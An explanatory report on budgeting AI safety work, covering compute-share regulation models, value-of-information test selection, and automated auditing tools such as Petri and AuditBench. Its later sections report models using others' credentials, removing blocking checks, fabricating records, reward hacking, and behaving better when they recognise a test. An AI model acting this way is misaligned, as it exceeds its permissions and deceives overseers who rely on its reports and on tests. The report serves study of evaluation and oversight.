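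Early spending has two advantages. Knowledge gained in the first month reduces the hazard in every later month, and Gan places three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because the lab then has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. For regulators who want to cap the monthly hazard, Gan (2026) adds in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a pause late in the takeoff cannot undo a breach of the cap that came before it.

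At this budget, the timing of safety work matters more than whether customers or capability research give up the compute for it. Moving safety work earlier, using compute taken from customers, gains 6.7 percentage points over keeping its share constant. Letting the regulator cut research as well adds at most another 0.9 points, even if customers cannot use the freed chips. For a lab that uses 65% of its compute for research, cutting research can add 8.5 points.

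Gan also runs a milder scenario, in which the probability falls from 25% to 14%. The two results look different, but they reflect the same reduction in danger. The chance of getting through a very short interval safely is one minus the hazard in that interval, and multiplying these chances over the whole takeoff gives e^(−H), where H is the total hazard. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

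P = 1 − e^(−H), which means H = −ln(1 − P)

A probability of 75% corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and 51% to 0.714. In the milder scenario, the total falls from 0.288 to 0.148. The schedule therefore cuts the hazard to about 51.5% of its starting value in both scenarios. Halving the hazard takes the square root of the chance of survival, so the probability drops by many percentage points when that chance is low. Gan multiplied all the danger by a constant to get from one scenario to the other, so the proportional cut had to stay the same, and the agreement between them is not extra evidence that the policy works.

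These percentages follow from illustrative assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios and policy proposals. The post gives the numbers "for the sake of example". The group also guesses that strict regulation could lower the 75% to about 40%, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would have that effect. Much of the benefit of safety spending in his model therefore comes from this assumption. Had he fitted the model to a fall to 50% instead, the best customer-funded schedule would have left the risk at 58%. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as he assumes and the dangers are otherwise the same, full speed carries a 97.9% risk, and a constant safety share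 of 14.5% lowers it only to 96.8%.

### The AI Futures Project's proposals

The AI Futures Project would have capability research give up most of the compute. Its main compute proposal would require frontier companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability work. The group is confident that aggressive limits would be good from roughly the start of Gan's takeoff, but its members disagree about whether to impose them sooner. The simplest version is a temporary pause, during which all compute must serve customers.

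In Gan's pace equation, a 5% research share stretches the takeoff from 18 months to about 33, a delay of about 15 months, which exceeds his 12-month limit. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would also advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for capability research would. That raises the share in the equation to 10%, and the takeoff then lasts about 28 months, a delay of about 10 months, which is within the limit.

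Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the shares. A company could cheat on the customer share by having an outside firm generate training data on its chips and send the data back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

The group wants auditors to enforce publication of work done on the safety share of compute, rather than decide which experiments count as safety research. Companies would have to publish all the results of that work and most of the code. A company that used the safety compute for capability research would pay for all the chips and share the findings with its competitors. But companies may keep their best production code out of these experiments to prevent leaks, and the results could then apply less to their real models. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough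 to be tolerable even if all of it went to capability research, and raise it once the rules worked. It would also let companies donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

Two of its other proposals do not set compute shares. One would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Under the other, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it, for example at 1% a month. The group considers this second proposal ideal but hard to carry out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, favours a rule that moves resources out of automated AI research only after that research crosses a danger threshold. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario with a much longer delay, in which the American and Chinese governments hold off superintelligence until 2040.

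### Rivals, learning and mislabelled work

Gan's regulator controls a single lab that has no goals of its own. Real labs compete, and each gains from finishing first while bearing only part of the danger its speed creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds this competition to the same scenario. Three racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule on research shares would extend it to 69 months. Making every racing lab spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%, but the common rule lowers it to 4.1%. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Competition therefore strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research, provided the rule binds every lab.

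The single-lab model uses a deadline to represent rivals. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The group puts the current lead at four to eight months, but says much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. A shorter deadline would not change Gan's results at the 11.5% budget, since none of the preferred schedules at that budget delays anything by more than 1.2 months. It would limit the much deeper cuts in the 70% and 25% proposal. Under a fixed deadline, a one-month delay also counts as harmless to the lab, although the lab could lose customers if a competitor released a better model in that time.

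The argument for spending early rests on Gan's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. By month 18 the lab has eight times as many chips as it began with, but it learns no more per month from 5% of them than it did from 5% at the start. If learning grew with the amount of compute, the lab would lose less by waiting. The model also leaves out researchers, and its best schedule gives safety teams about seven times their usual share of chips on the first day, more than a real company could staff at once.

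The AI Futures Project believes that slowing down late in the takeoff is more valuable than slowing down early, because more capable models can help with alignment research. In Gan's baseline, better models make capability research ten times faster but don't make safety research more productive. He calculates that safety productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff before the best policy could shift safety compute later relative to customers' compute. A tenfold rise would exceed that threshold, but that alone would not guarantee the shift. So the case for using safety compute early is weaker if AI is nearly as useful for safety research as for capability research.

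Gan's model also assumes that the regulator can tell safety work from capability work. He tests a case where correctly labelled safety work speeds up capabilities, with each unit of safety compute advancing them as much as 0.2 units of capability research. Under a fixed rule, this raises the risk by less than a percentage point. But customers also lose less under the rule because of the spillover, so a regulator who knew about it could require more safety compute and reduce the risk by over five points. Gan does not model a company that labels its capability research as safety work, in which case the regulator would be moving compute from customers to research that speeds up the takeoff.

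## Dividing a fixed safety budget among questions

After executives set the safety budget, they still have to choose which questions to spend it on. A team might want to know whether a new model could help someone write malware and whether last month's filter still works, but have time to answer only one of these questions before the release. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to compare them by estimating how much each answer would improve the coming decision.

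### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much the expected cost of a decision falls if someone runs a test before deciding. For a choice among actions *a* (such as releasing a model or holding it back) and a test with possible results *r*, it is

value = min over *a* of E[cost of *a*] − E over *r* of (min over *a* of E[cost of *a*, given *r*])

E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The part before the minus sign is the cost of the best action now. The part after it is the cost of the best action for each possible result, averaged by how likely the results are. The test is worth running if its value exceeds its cost. If the best action would be the same after every result, the two parts are equal and the test has no value for this decision, even if the researchers learn a lot from it.

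Ronald Howard set out the theory in 1966 in "Information Value Theory", reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). In his example, a company bids for a contract. Its cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its cost exactly before bidding would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the rivals' lowest bid would add 27/96.

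Knowing the rivals' bid is therefore 27 times as valuable as knowing the company's own cost, although the bid's range is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rivals' bid can go just below it, or stay out if the price is too low. Knowing its own cost only lets the company adjust its bid. Similarly, the safety question a team is least sure about may not be the one most worth answering.

Howard's figures assume perfect knowledge, so they are upper limits. The company should not pay accountants more than 1/96 to study its costs, because even a flawless study would be worth no more than that.

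### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would cause a loss of 100, in units that cover harm to both the public and the company. Holding it back would cause a loss of 15, whether or not the flaw is there. Without a test, the expected loss from releasing is 0.10 × 100 = 10, which is less than 15, so the developer releases the model.

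Now suppose a test catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. The developer holds back any model the test flags and releases the rest.

Chance of an alarm: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17
Cost of holding back: 0.17 × 15 = 2.55
Cost of missed flaws: 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2.00
Total: 4.55

The test reduces the expected loss from 10 to 4.55, a reduction of 5.45. A perfect test would reduce it by 8.5, to 1.5, because the developer would hold back only flawed models. The imperfect test is valuable because its result changes what the developer should do. An alarm raises the chance of a flaw to 0.08/0.17, or 47%, so the expected loss from releasing would be 47. A clean result lowers the chance to 2.4% and the expected loss from releasing to 2.4.

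The team could improve on this by raising detection to 90%. Alarms would rise to 18% of cases, costing 2.70, and missed flaws would fall to 1%, costing 1.00, for a total cost of 3.70.

Alternatively, it could check each alarm with an independent second test that has 90% detection and 10% false positives, and hold the model back only if both tests raise an alarm. It would then hold the model back for a real flaw in 0.08 × 0.90 = 7.2% of cases and for a false alarm in 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.9%. Holding back costs 0.081 × 15 = 1.215. But the second test misses some real flaws that the first one caught, so missed flaws rise from 2% of cases to 2.8% and cost 2.80. The total is about 4.02.

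The table also shows the totals if holding back costs 30. The last column is the cost of the tests, assuming that a specialist's day costs 0.1, the original test takes ten days, better detection takes another ten, and a check takes five.

| Plan | Expected cost if holding costs 15 | Expected cost if holding costs 30 | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Test with 80% detection | 4.55 | 7.10 | 1 |
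| Test with 90% detection | 3.70 | 6.40 | 2 |
| Test with 80% detection, then check alarms | 4.02 | 5.23 | 1.09 |

Excluding the cost of testing, better detection is worth more than checking when delaying deployment costs 15, but less when the delay costs 30. The two are worth the same when the delay costs about 18.2. Checking removes nine tenths of the false alarms, so it becomes more valuable as the delay caused by each one gets more expensive.

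Accounting for test costs changes the answer. The team checks only after an alarm, which happens 17% of the time, so checking has an expected cost of 0.17 × 0.5, or about 0.09. If holding back costs 15, the total is 5.10 for the plan with checks, 5.55 for the original test and 5.70 for the test with 90% detection. Raising detection to 90% therefore isn't worth the ten specialist days it takes.

Health economists, who use these methods to decide which medical trials to fund, also count the losses caused by delay. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* subtracts both the cost of further research and the loss from making patients and doctors wait for a recommendation. If checking an alarm delayed the release by a week, the developer would have to add the loss from that week to the 0.09.

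Several tests together can save more or less than the sum of what each saves alone. Better detection saves 0.85 on its own and checking saves 0.54, but together they save 1.30, less than the sum of 1.39. In Howard's example, knowing both numbers was worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. A team therefore has to revalue the remaining tests each time it commits to one.

### When two tests make the same mistakes

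The expected cost of 4.02 assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose both tests use the same simulated office, and a confusing instruction there makes sound models look dishonest. The second test might then repeat half of the first test's false alarms instead of a tenth. False alarms would cause a hold in 4.5% of cases, and the expected cost would be 0.117 × 15 + 2.80, or about 4.56. A model that failed the first test and passed the second would have a 15.1% chance of a flaw. Releasing it would have a slightly higher expected cost than holding it back, so the developer would do at least as well to ignore the second result.

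If the two tests also tended to catch the same flaws, the second test would wrongly clear fewer of them, which would help a little. If the tests made exactly the same errors, the second would confirm every alarm from the first and save nothing.

Correlation does more damage when a developer relies on many tests to screen out bad models. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculated how many tests a model must pass for 99% of passing models to be acceptable. In the example, there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, and each test passes 30% of the bad candidates and fails 5% of the good ones. Eight tests are enough if they are independent. If the hidden scores behind the test results have a correlation of 0.3, the number rises to 74, and at 0.5 it rises to 5,182. Requiring models to pass all 5,182 tests would also reject more than nine in ten good models.

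Pollanen's figures are calculations for assumed error rates, and a company may have only one or two candidates for release rather than a thousand. But he also found that misjudging the correlation could matter more than how strict the rule was. If 500 candidates must each pass 12 tests, the expected number of bad releases is 0.4 with a correlation of 0.2 and 4.3 with a correlation of 0.4. Measuring the correlation takes many models already known to be good or bad, which frontier developers don't have. They can still make shared errors less likely by giving the second test different tasks, a different grader and different staff.

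### From decisions to a ranked list

A safety team can start its budget with a calendar of upcoming decisions on training, internal use and release, and note beside each one the results that would change it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling which decisions depend on an evaluation before developing it, because that choice affects every other part of the design. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) likewise covers which outcomes would lead to which actions, such as blocking a release, redesigning the system or monitoring it more closely.

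This step removes some tests from the list. For example, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) considers a model that shows no dangerous capability before the developer adds safeguards. Such a model may be safe to deploy even if later tests find it willing to help with dangerous requests, so those tests might not change the decision. This holds only if the model was unlikely to fail the capability test by accident.

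*From More to Better* (2026) advises that every evaluation should have a clear role, which can be informing a decision to block a release or helping engineers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent. It also warns that each additional evaluation makes the whole set harder to interpret. Additional evaluations therefore take up more of decision-makers' attention, which a budget covering only chips and salaries leaves out.

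The team can then rank the tests by expected saving per unit of the scarcest resource. The next table does this for the example above, with specialist days as the scarcest resource and holding back set at 15. It also includes an invented test that would inform the decision on whether to let staff use the model.

| Work | Expected saving | Expected specialist days | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
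| Check alarms from the release test | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Release test with 80% detection | 5.45 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Test before internal use | 1.20 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Raise the release test to 90% detection | 0.77 | 10 | 0.08 |

With 20 specialist days, the team should do everything except raise detection. That takes 19 days, including five that the team must keep free for a check but will probably not need. If chips were the scarce resource, the order of priorities could be quite different.

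It often makes sense to start with a cheap test and pay for a better one only if the result leaves doubt. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends this to regulators deciding how much testing to require under the European Union's AI Act. It compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. HonestCyberEval points the model to the sections of code with planted flaws. A model that still fails is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success shows little because the test gives the model so much help. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up, and CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require the last two only for models that pass HonestCyberEval or show other signs of risk.

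### How far to trust the ranking

Developers who rank tests by estimated value will usually have overestimated the value of the top one. Oil companies learned this from auctions of drilling rights. In a paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, Capen, Clapp and Campbell describe a hypothetical sale of ten tracts, together worth $100 million, to bidders whose estimates are right on average. With two bidders, the highest estimates for each tract add up to $139 million, and with 16 they add up to $325 million. The winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the tract's value the most, which they call the winner's curse.

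A team choosing the best of 16 proposed tests has the same problem, especially if researchers estimate the value of their own proposals. The team can move the least certain estimates towards the average for similar past tests. It can also record which tests changed a decision and use that record to make later estimates.

Expert surveys are open to the same error. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 did. They scored areas from 1 to 5 on importance (how much solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (how much progress an extra $10 million could buy over two years). The survey then multiplied each area's average importance score by its average tractability score.

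The study of how abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 out of 25, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70 from nine ratings on each scale, arguably making it the better-supported priority. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about improving tests for dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional. Multiplying importance by tractability gives something that resembles saving per dollar, but a scale from 1 to 5 can't show that one area is worth a hundred times as much as another.

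*AI Security Priorities* (2026) drew on more than 20 experts to identify the ten most important areas of AI security and, separately, the ten most cost-effective. Surveys of importance or cost-effectiveness help a developer find candidates for funding, but the developer still has to ask which of its own decisions the work would affect.

### When to stop, and what to hold in reserve

The team should stop testing when the resources for the next test would do more good elsewhere, including on the next model. That point depends on the problem. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) estimated it for two scientific datasets by comparing the cost of gathering more evidence on unclear cases with the cost of a wrong decision. For an electronic property of materials, more evidence was worth gathering if it cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. For toxicity data, the limit was 1.18%.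 The difference between these limits is a good reason not to borrow a stopping point from another field.

An open-ended investigation is harder to stop by this rule because nobody knows what it might find. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical rule for this case, based on estimating the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen. The idea comes from a method also used to count animal species, in which many species seen only once suggest that there are more to find. The procedure sets an upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure and updates it after every session. The limit stays valid however often the team checks it, so the team can stop as soon as it falls below a threshold set in advance.

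They tried the rule on records of real coding sessions, which contained 538 kinds of failure. Getting the limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, each with a correct label for whether the agent had failed. A version that relied mostly on an AI judge, with occasional checks against correct labels, needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. It would suit a team that has few expert reviewers but enough computing power for the extra sessions.

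A limit of 10% is loose, since one session in ten could still reveal a new kind of failure, and detecting much rarer behaviour requires far larger samples. The rule also assumes that the test tasks resemble what customers will ask for, or differ from it in a known way. It gives every new kind of failure equal weight, so a new way to misname a file counts as much as a new way to escape the agent's network. A developer could address this by applying the rule only to severe failures.

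A ranking by expected saving leaves out problems that nobody has listed, because they have no estimate. The team therefore has to reserve time for them before it ranks anything, and let the people who use that time choose what to look at. The size of the reserve is a judgement, but results from a test like the one Li and colleagues ran can inform it. If new kinds of failure are still turning up every few sessions, the list of known questions is probably missing a lot, and the team should increase the reserve. If new kinds have become rare, the team can move some of the time to checking and fixing what it has found.

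### The limits of expected-value budgeting

The most common complaint about these calculations is that the probabilities are invented. Nobody has examined a thousand similar models to check whether a tenth were seriously flawed. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, acknowledge that quantifying every uncertainty is difficult even in public health, where the data are much better.

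Rough estimates are often enough, though. In the worked example, the original test is worth its cost of 1 if the chance of a flaw is between about 3.6% and 41%. Without running the test, the developer should release the model if the chance is below that range and hold it back if the chance is above it. Two researchers whose estimates differ by a factor of ten could still agree to run the test. A team can do the same calculation for its own case and debate the probability only if its members' estimates fall on different sides of a limit.

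Extreme harms are a bigger problem. If releasing a flawed model cost 10,000 instead of 100, the developer would hold it back without a test, since releasing it would have an expected cost of 1,000. The original test would then be worthless, because even a clean result would leave a 2.4% chance of a flaw and an expected cost of about 241, still more than the cost of holding the model back. With the same rate of false positives, a test would have to catch about 98.8% of flaws before a clean result could justify release. So the method may lead a developer to spend a great deal on one very reliable test, or nothing at all, depending on a damage figure that nobody can check.

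Under a cap on risk, like the one the AI Futures Project favours, developers don't need that figure, only the cheapest evidence that they are below the cap. Mougan and colleagues also note that European law requires precaution as well as proportionality. They think this is a strong reason to continue testing until evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate, even when that is burdensome. They don't think any single number can measure how informative an evaluation is, so the comparison will always require some judgement.

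The value of a test also depends on whose costs are counted. If a company would bear only a fifth of the harm from a flawed release, it might count that harm as 20, where the public would count 100. After an alarm from the test, the company's expected loss from releasing would be 9.4, less than the 15 it costs to hold back. The company would release whatever the result, so it would have no reason to pay for the test. The public would then lose a test worth 5.45, even though the company had made no error in its calculation.

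A test is also worth less if executives may disregard its results, a danger raised in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). If they would act on only half of the alarms in the example, the saving drops from 5.45 to about 2.7. A team could gain more by spending its next ten days getting executives to commit to a response in advance than by improving detection.

Models that recognise tests can lower the detection rate until further testing is useless. With false positives at 10%, the original test saves nothing once detection falls below about 16%, because even an alarm would no longer justify holding the model back. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses an AI that sometimes sees unmistakable evidence of whether it is in a test. In one case, a misaligned AI complies in every test and may still misbehave after release. More tests of the same kind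 would never catch it, so the team would have to spend the money on other work, such as making tests harder to recognise or inspecting the model's internal activity.

A team that counts only the next release will undervalue research whose benefits come later. A study that cost 6 and raised detection from 80% to 90% would save only 0.85 on one release, but if the improvement lasted, the total savings would exceed the study's cost by the eighth release. Health economists make a similar correction when they multiply the benefit per patient by the number of current and future patients a decision will affect.

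The correction works only when someone can say what the research would improve. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that their two-year, $10 million framing would disadvantage slow research, and they separately listed eight areas that experts rated highly important but not tractable on that scale. Some were large engineering projects, such as securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software. Others aimed to understand how models reason internally, which might eventually support decisions that nobody can yet describe. A developer that wants this work has to fund it from a separate share of the budget and, since there is no release decision to judge it by, ask whether other researchers find the results sound and useful.

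## Searching for dangerous behaviour

An investigation begins with a list of behaviours to look for. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how the company's researchers make such lists for Petri, a free tool in which one AI model tests another. They spend most of their time gathering ideas from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. Some of the ideas apply only to future, more capable models. The researchers then drop duplicates and try the rest on a few models, including old ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily. If even an old model behaves well, the scenario may be too weak to prompt misbehaviour.

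### From scenarios to suspicious transcripts

In Petri, a researcher writes each test idea as a short instruction. In one, the model under test receives private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. An auditor model reads the instruction, fills in the details, and plays both the user and the software tools that the tested model tries to use. Judge models then score the transcript, the full record of the conversation, for traits such as deceiving the user. The January 2026 version has 181 instructions. Two auditors each run every instruction once, which gives 362 transcripts per tested model, and three judges score every transcript. According to Anthropic, a researcher can test a new idea this way with minutes of hands-on work.

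Experts can read only a small fraction of the transcripts, so other models filter them first. Suppose a team produces 20,000. If a cheap model flags 600 of them and a stronger model passes on the 60 most worrying, an expert who spends ten minutes on each needs ten hours. Many of the 60 will be false alarms, and the filters will also miss some real cases. The team can measure how many by adding known bad transcripts to the set. If the cheap model catches 70% of them and the stronger model keeps 90% of those, 37% of real cases never reach the expert.

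Some transcripts are ambiguous even to an expert reader. A model that reports a wrong result may have made a mistake or lied. Researchers can then use interpretability tools, which translate parts of a model's internal activity into concepts that people can read. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. An investigator with these tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the readings show a hidden state, such as a belief that the situation is a test. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the state to a concrete choice the model made.

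A broad search can also lead to a narrower one. Anthropic has connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines chosen behaviours in much more depth. It has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other companies will see Petri's results as neutral.

OpenAI gives its auditing agents a large amount of compute to search for failures, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user. But the results depend on the auditors' access and compute, and they don't show how often a problem occurs in real use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* noted in its account of the same OpenAI post. OpenAI combines these audits with monitoring and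 fixed tests that compare each model with the previous one. A developer that spent its whole search budget on auditing agents would find striking failures without knowing whether they were common or becoming rarer.

### How often automated auditors succeed

Nobody knows how many dangerous behaviours a real model has, so a search that finds five could have missed one or fifty. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and had been trained further not to confess to it.

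The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Testing one set took 896 investigations and about 22 million tokens of the agent's output. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
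|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The agent did better with the helper because the helper tried many varied prompts at once. When the agent wrote the prompts for the same three techniques itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

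Petri performed poorly on average, but it helped the agent identify models that defer too much to users. The agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, against 17 with chat alone. For a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 with chat alone. If the runs are independent, two chat-only investigations would catch the deference 46% of the time, while one with chat alone and one with Petri's summaries would catch it 74% of the time. For animal welfare, the mixed pair would succeed 97% of the time instead of nearly 100%. A team that can run two searches should therefore usually use a different method for each.

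Tools that read a model's internals helped only with some of the easier models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent using these tools sometimes underused them, failed to separate useful output from noise, or failed to form a guess from good evidence. A developer should therefore test a new tool with the agent that will use it before paying to run it on every model.

These success rates may not carry over to real models. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a safety team would have to follow up every wrong one. Hidden behaviours were also much harder to detect when the researchers planted them through example conversations instead of written descriptions, and harder still when they trained the models more effectively not to confess. Behaviour that a model had learned to hide during ordinary training could be even harder to find. But a stronger auditor with a larger budget would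 probably do better than Haiku.

### How many runs are enough

A search that finds nothing still limits how common a behaviour can be. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the rule to several sample sizes. Its third column shows the chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

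| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Failures in 10 million uses, at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | Over 99.9% | 300 |

A behaviour that occurs on average once in every 10,000 uses would occur about 1,000 times in 10 million uses, yet a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of never seeing it. Whether that justifies paying for 30,000 runs depends on how much harm the behaviour would cause. The case is much stronger if the model might delete databases than if it might reply rudely.

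When filters miss real cases, they weaken the upper bound a team can put on the failure rate. In the example with 20,000 transcripts, only 63% of real cases reach the expert, so the search is equivalent to reading 12,600 transcripts perfectly. If the expert sees no failures, the team can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 4,200, compared with 1 in 6,700 if the filters had missed nothing.

Repeating scenarios also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If a model had no failures in all 362 Petri transcripts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.8% on its failure rate. But Petri uses each instruction twice, and whether a model fails may depend mostly on the scenario. The effective sample could then be as small as 181, which would raise the bound to 1.7%. Both bounds apply to scenarios that researchers thought of, not to what customers will ask for.

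Researchers can learn more from a small sample by testing a model in tempting scenarios. If a scenario makes a behaviour 100 times more likely than it is in ordinary use, 300 runs without the behaviour are as informative as 30,000 such runs in ordinary use. But researchers rarely know how much more likely a scenario makes the behaviour, so they can't use the failure rate in that scenario to work out the rate for customers.

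### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small sample of prompts by measuring how likely each one is to cause a failure. A model might comply with a prompt once in 10,000 tries and refuse the rest. A single try would almost certainly look safe, but the prompt has what they call an elicitation probability of 0.0001.

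Most of the danger at scale comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let *p*(*n*) be the level that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues take the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and fit a straight line:

−ln(−ln p(n)) = α + β ln n

With this line, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 works one time in 10⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 works one time in 10⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so it should halve again to 2 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and to 1 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer that saw no failures in 1,000 attempts would then expect 100,000 attempts to include a prompt that works one time in ten.

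The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a loose standard, since a forecast of 1% meets it if the true value is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The method underestimated the risk from the single riskiest prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Forecasts can also help a developer divide compute between models that generate attacks, by showing which is likely to find the worst prompt in a longer run.

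The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those the model will receive after release, which is false when attackers learn from failed attempts. It also assumes that the pattern among the ten riskiest prompts continues beyond them, but a pattern in so few points can easily be misleading.

The method is also far more practical for short answers than for agents because of the computation required. When the dangerous output is a fixed piece of text, researchers can calculate its probability in one pass through the model. For an agent that works for hours and can go wrong in many ways, they would have to repeat the session. Seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure takes about 10,000 repeats, so a set of 1,000 tasks would need ten million sessions.

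### Why a clean result can mislead

A model may pass a safety test because the testers did too little to draw out its abilities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the system card in which Anthropic reports its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, 32 participants had up to 16 hours to work on difficult scientific scenarios with the model's help, which amounts to 512 hours of skilled work if all of them used the full time. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the teams also reported significant problems with the product and its tools that were not necessarily the model's fault. Software problems may therefore have lowered some of the scores, and engineers could have fixed them beforehand with much less work than repeating the exercise would take.

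The choice of scenarios can matter as much as the model. In the security company Gray Swan's tests for reward hacking, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rate of about 30% for the same model on another benchmark, which is still in development. Neither figure predicts how often customers will see the model cheat.

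Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem when it changes how the model behaves. peralice measured this effect by adding a line to a task telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, partly because such runs are expensive, so its result is tentative. If it holds, a developer whose test was easy to recognise as a test would have underestimated the new model's rate of cheating almost fivefold.

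Models that recognise a test don't always look safer in it. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions, but their beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The researchers matched tests to real sessions only roughly, and six models are a small sample.

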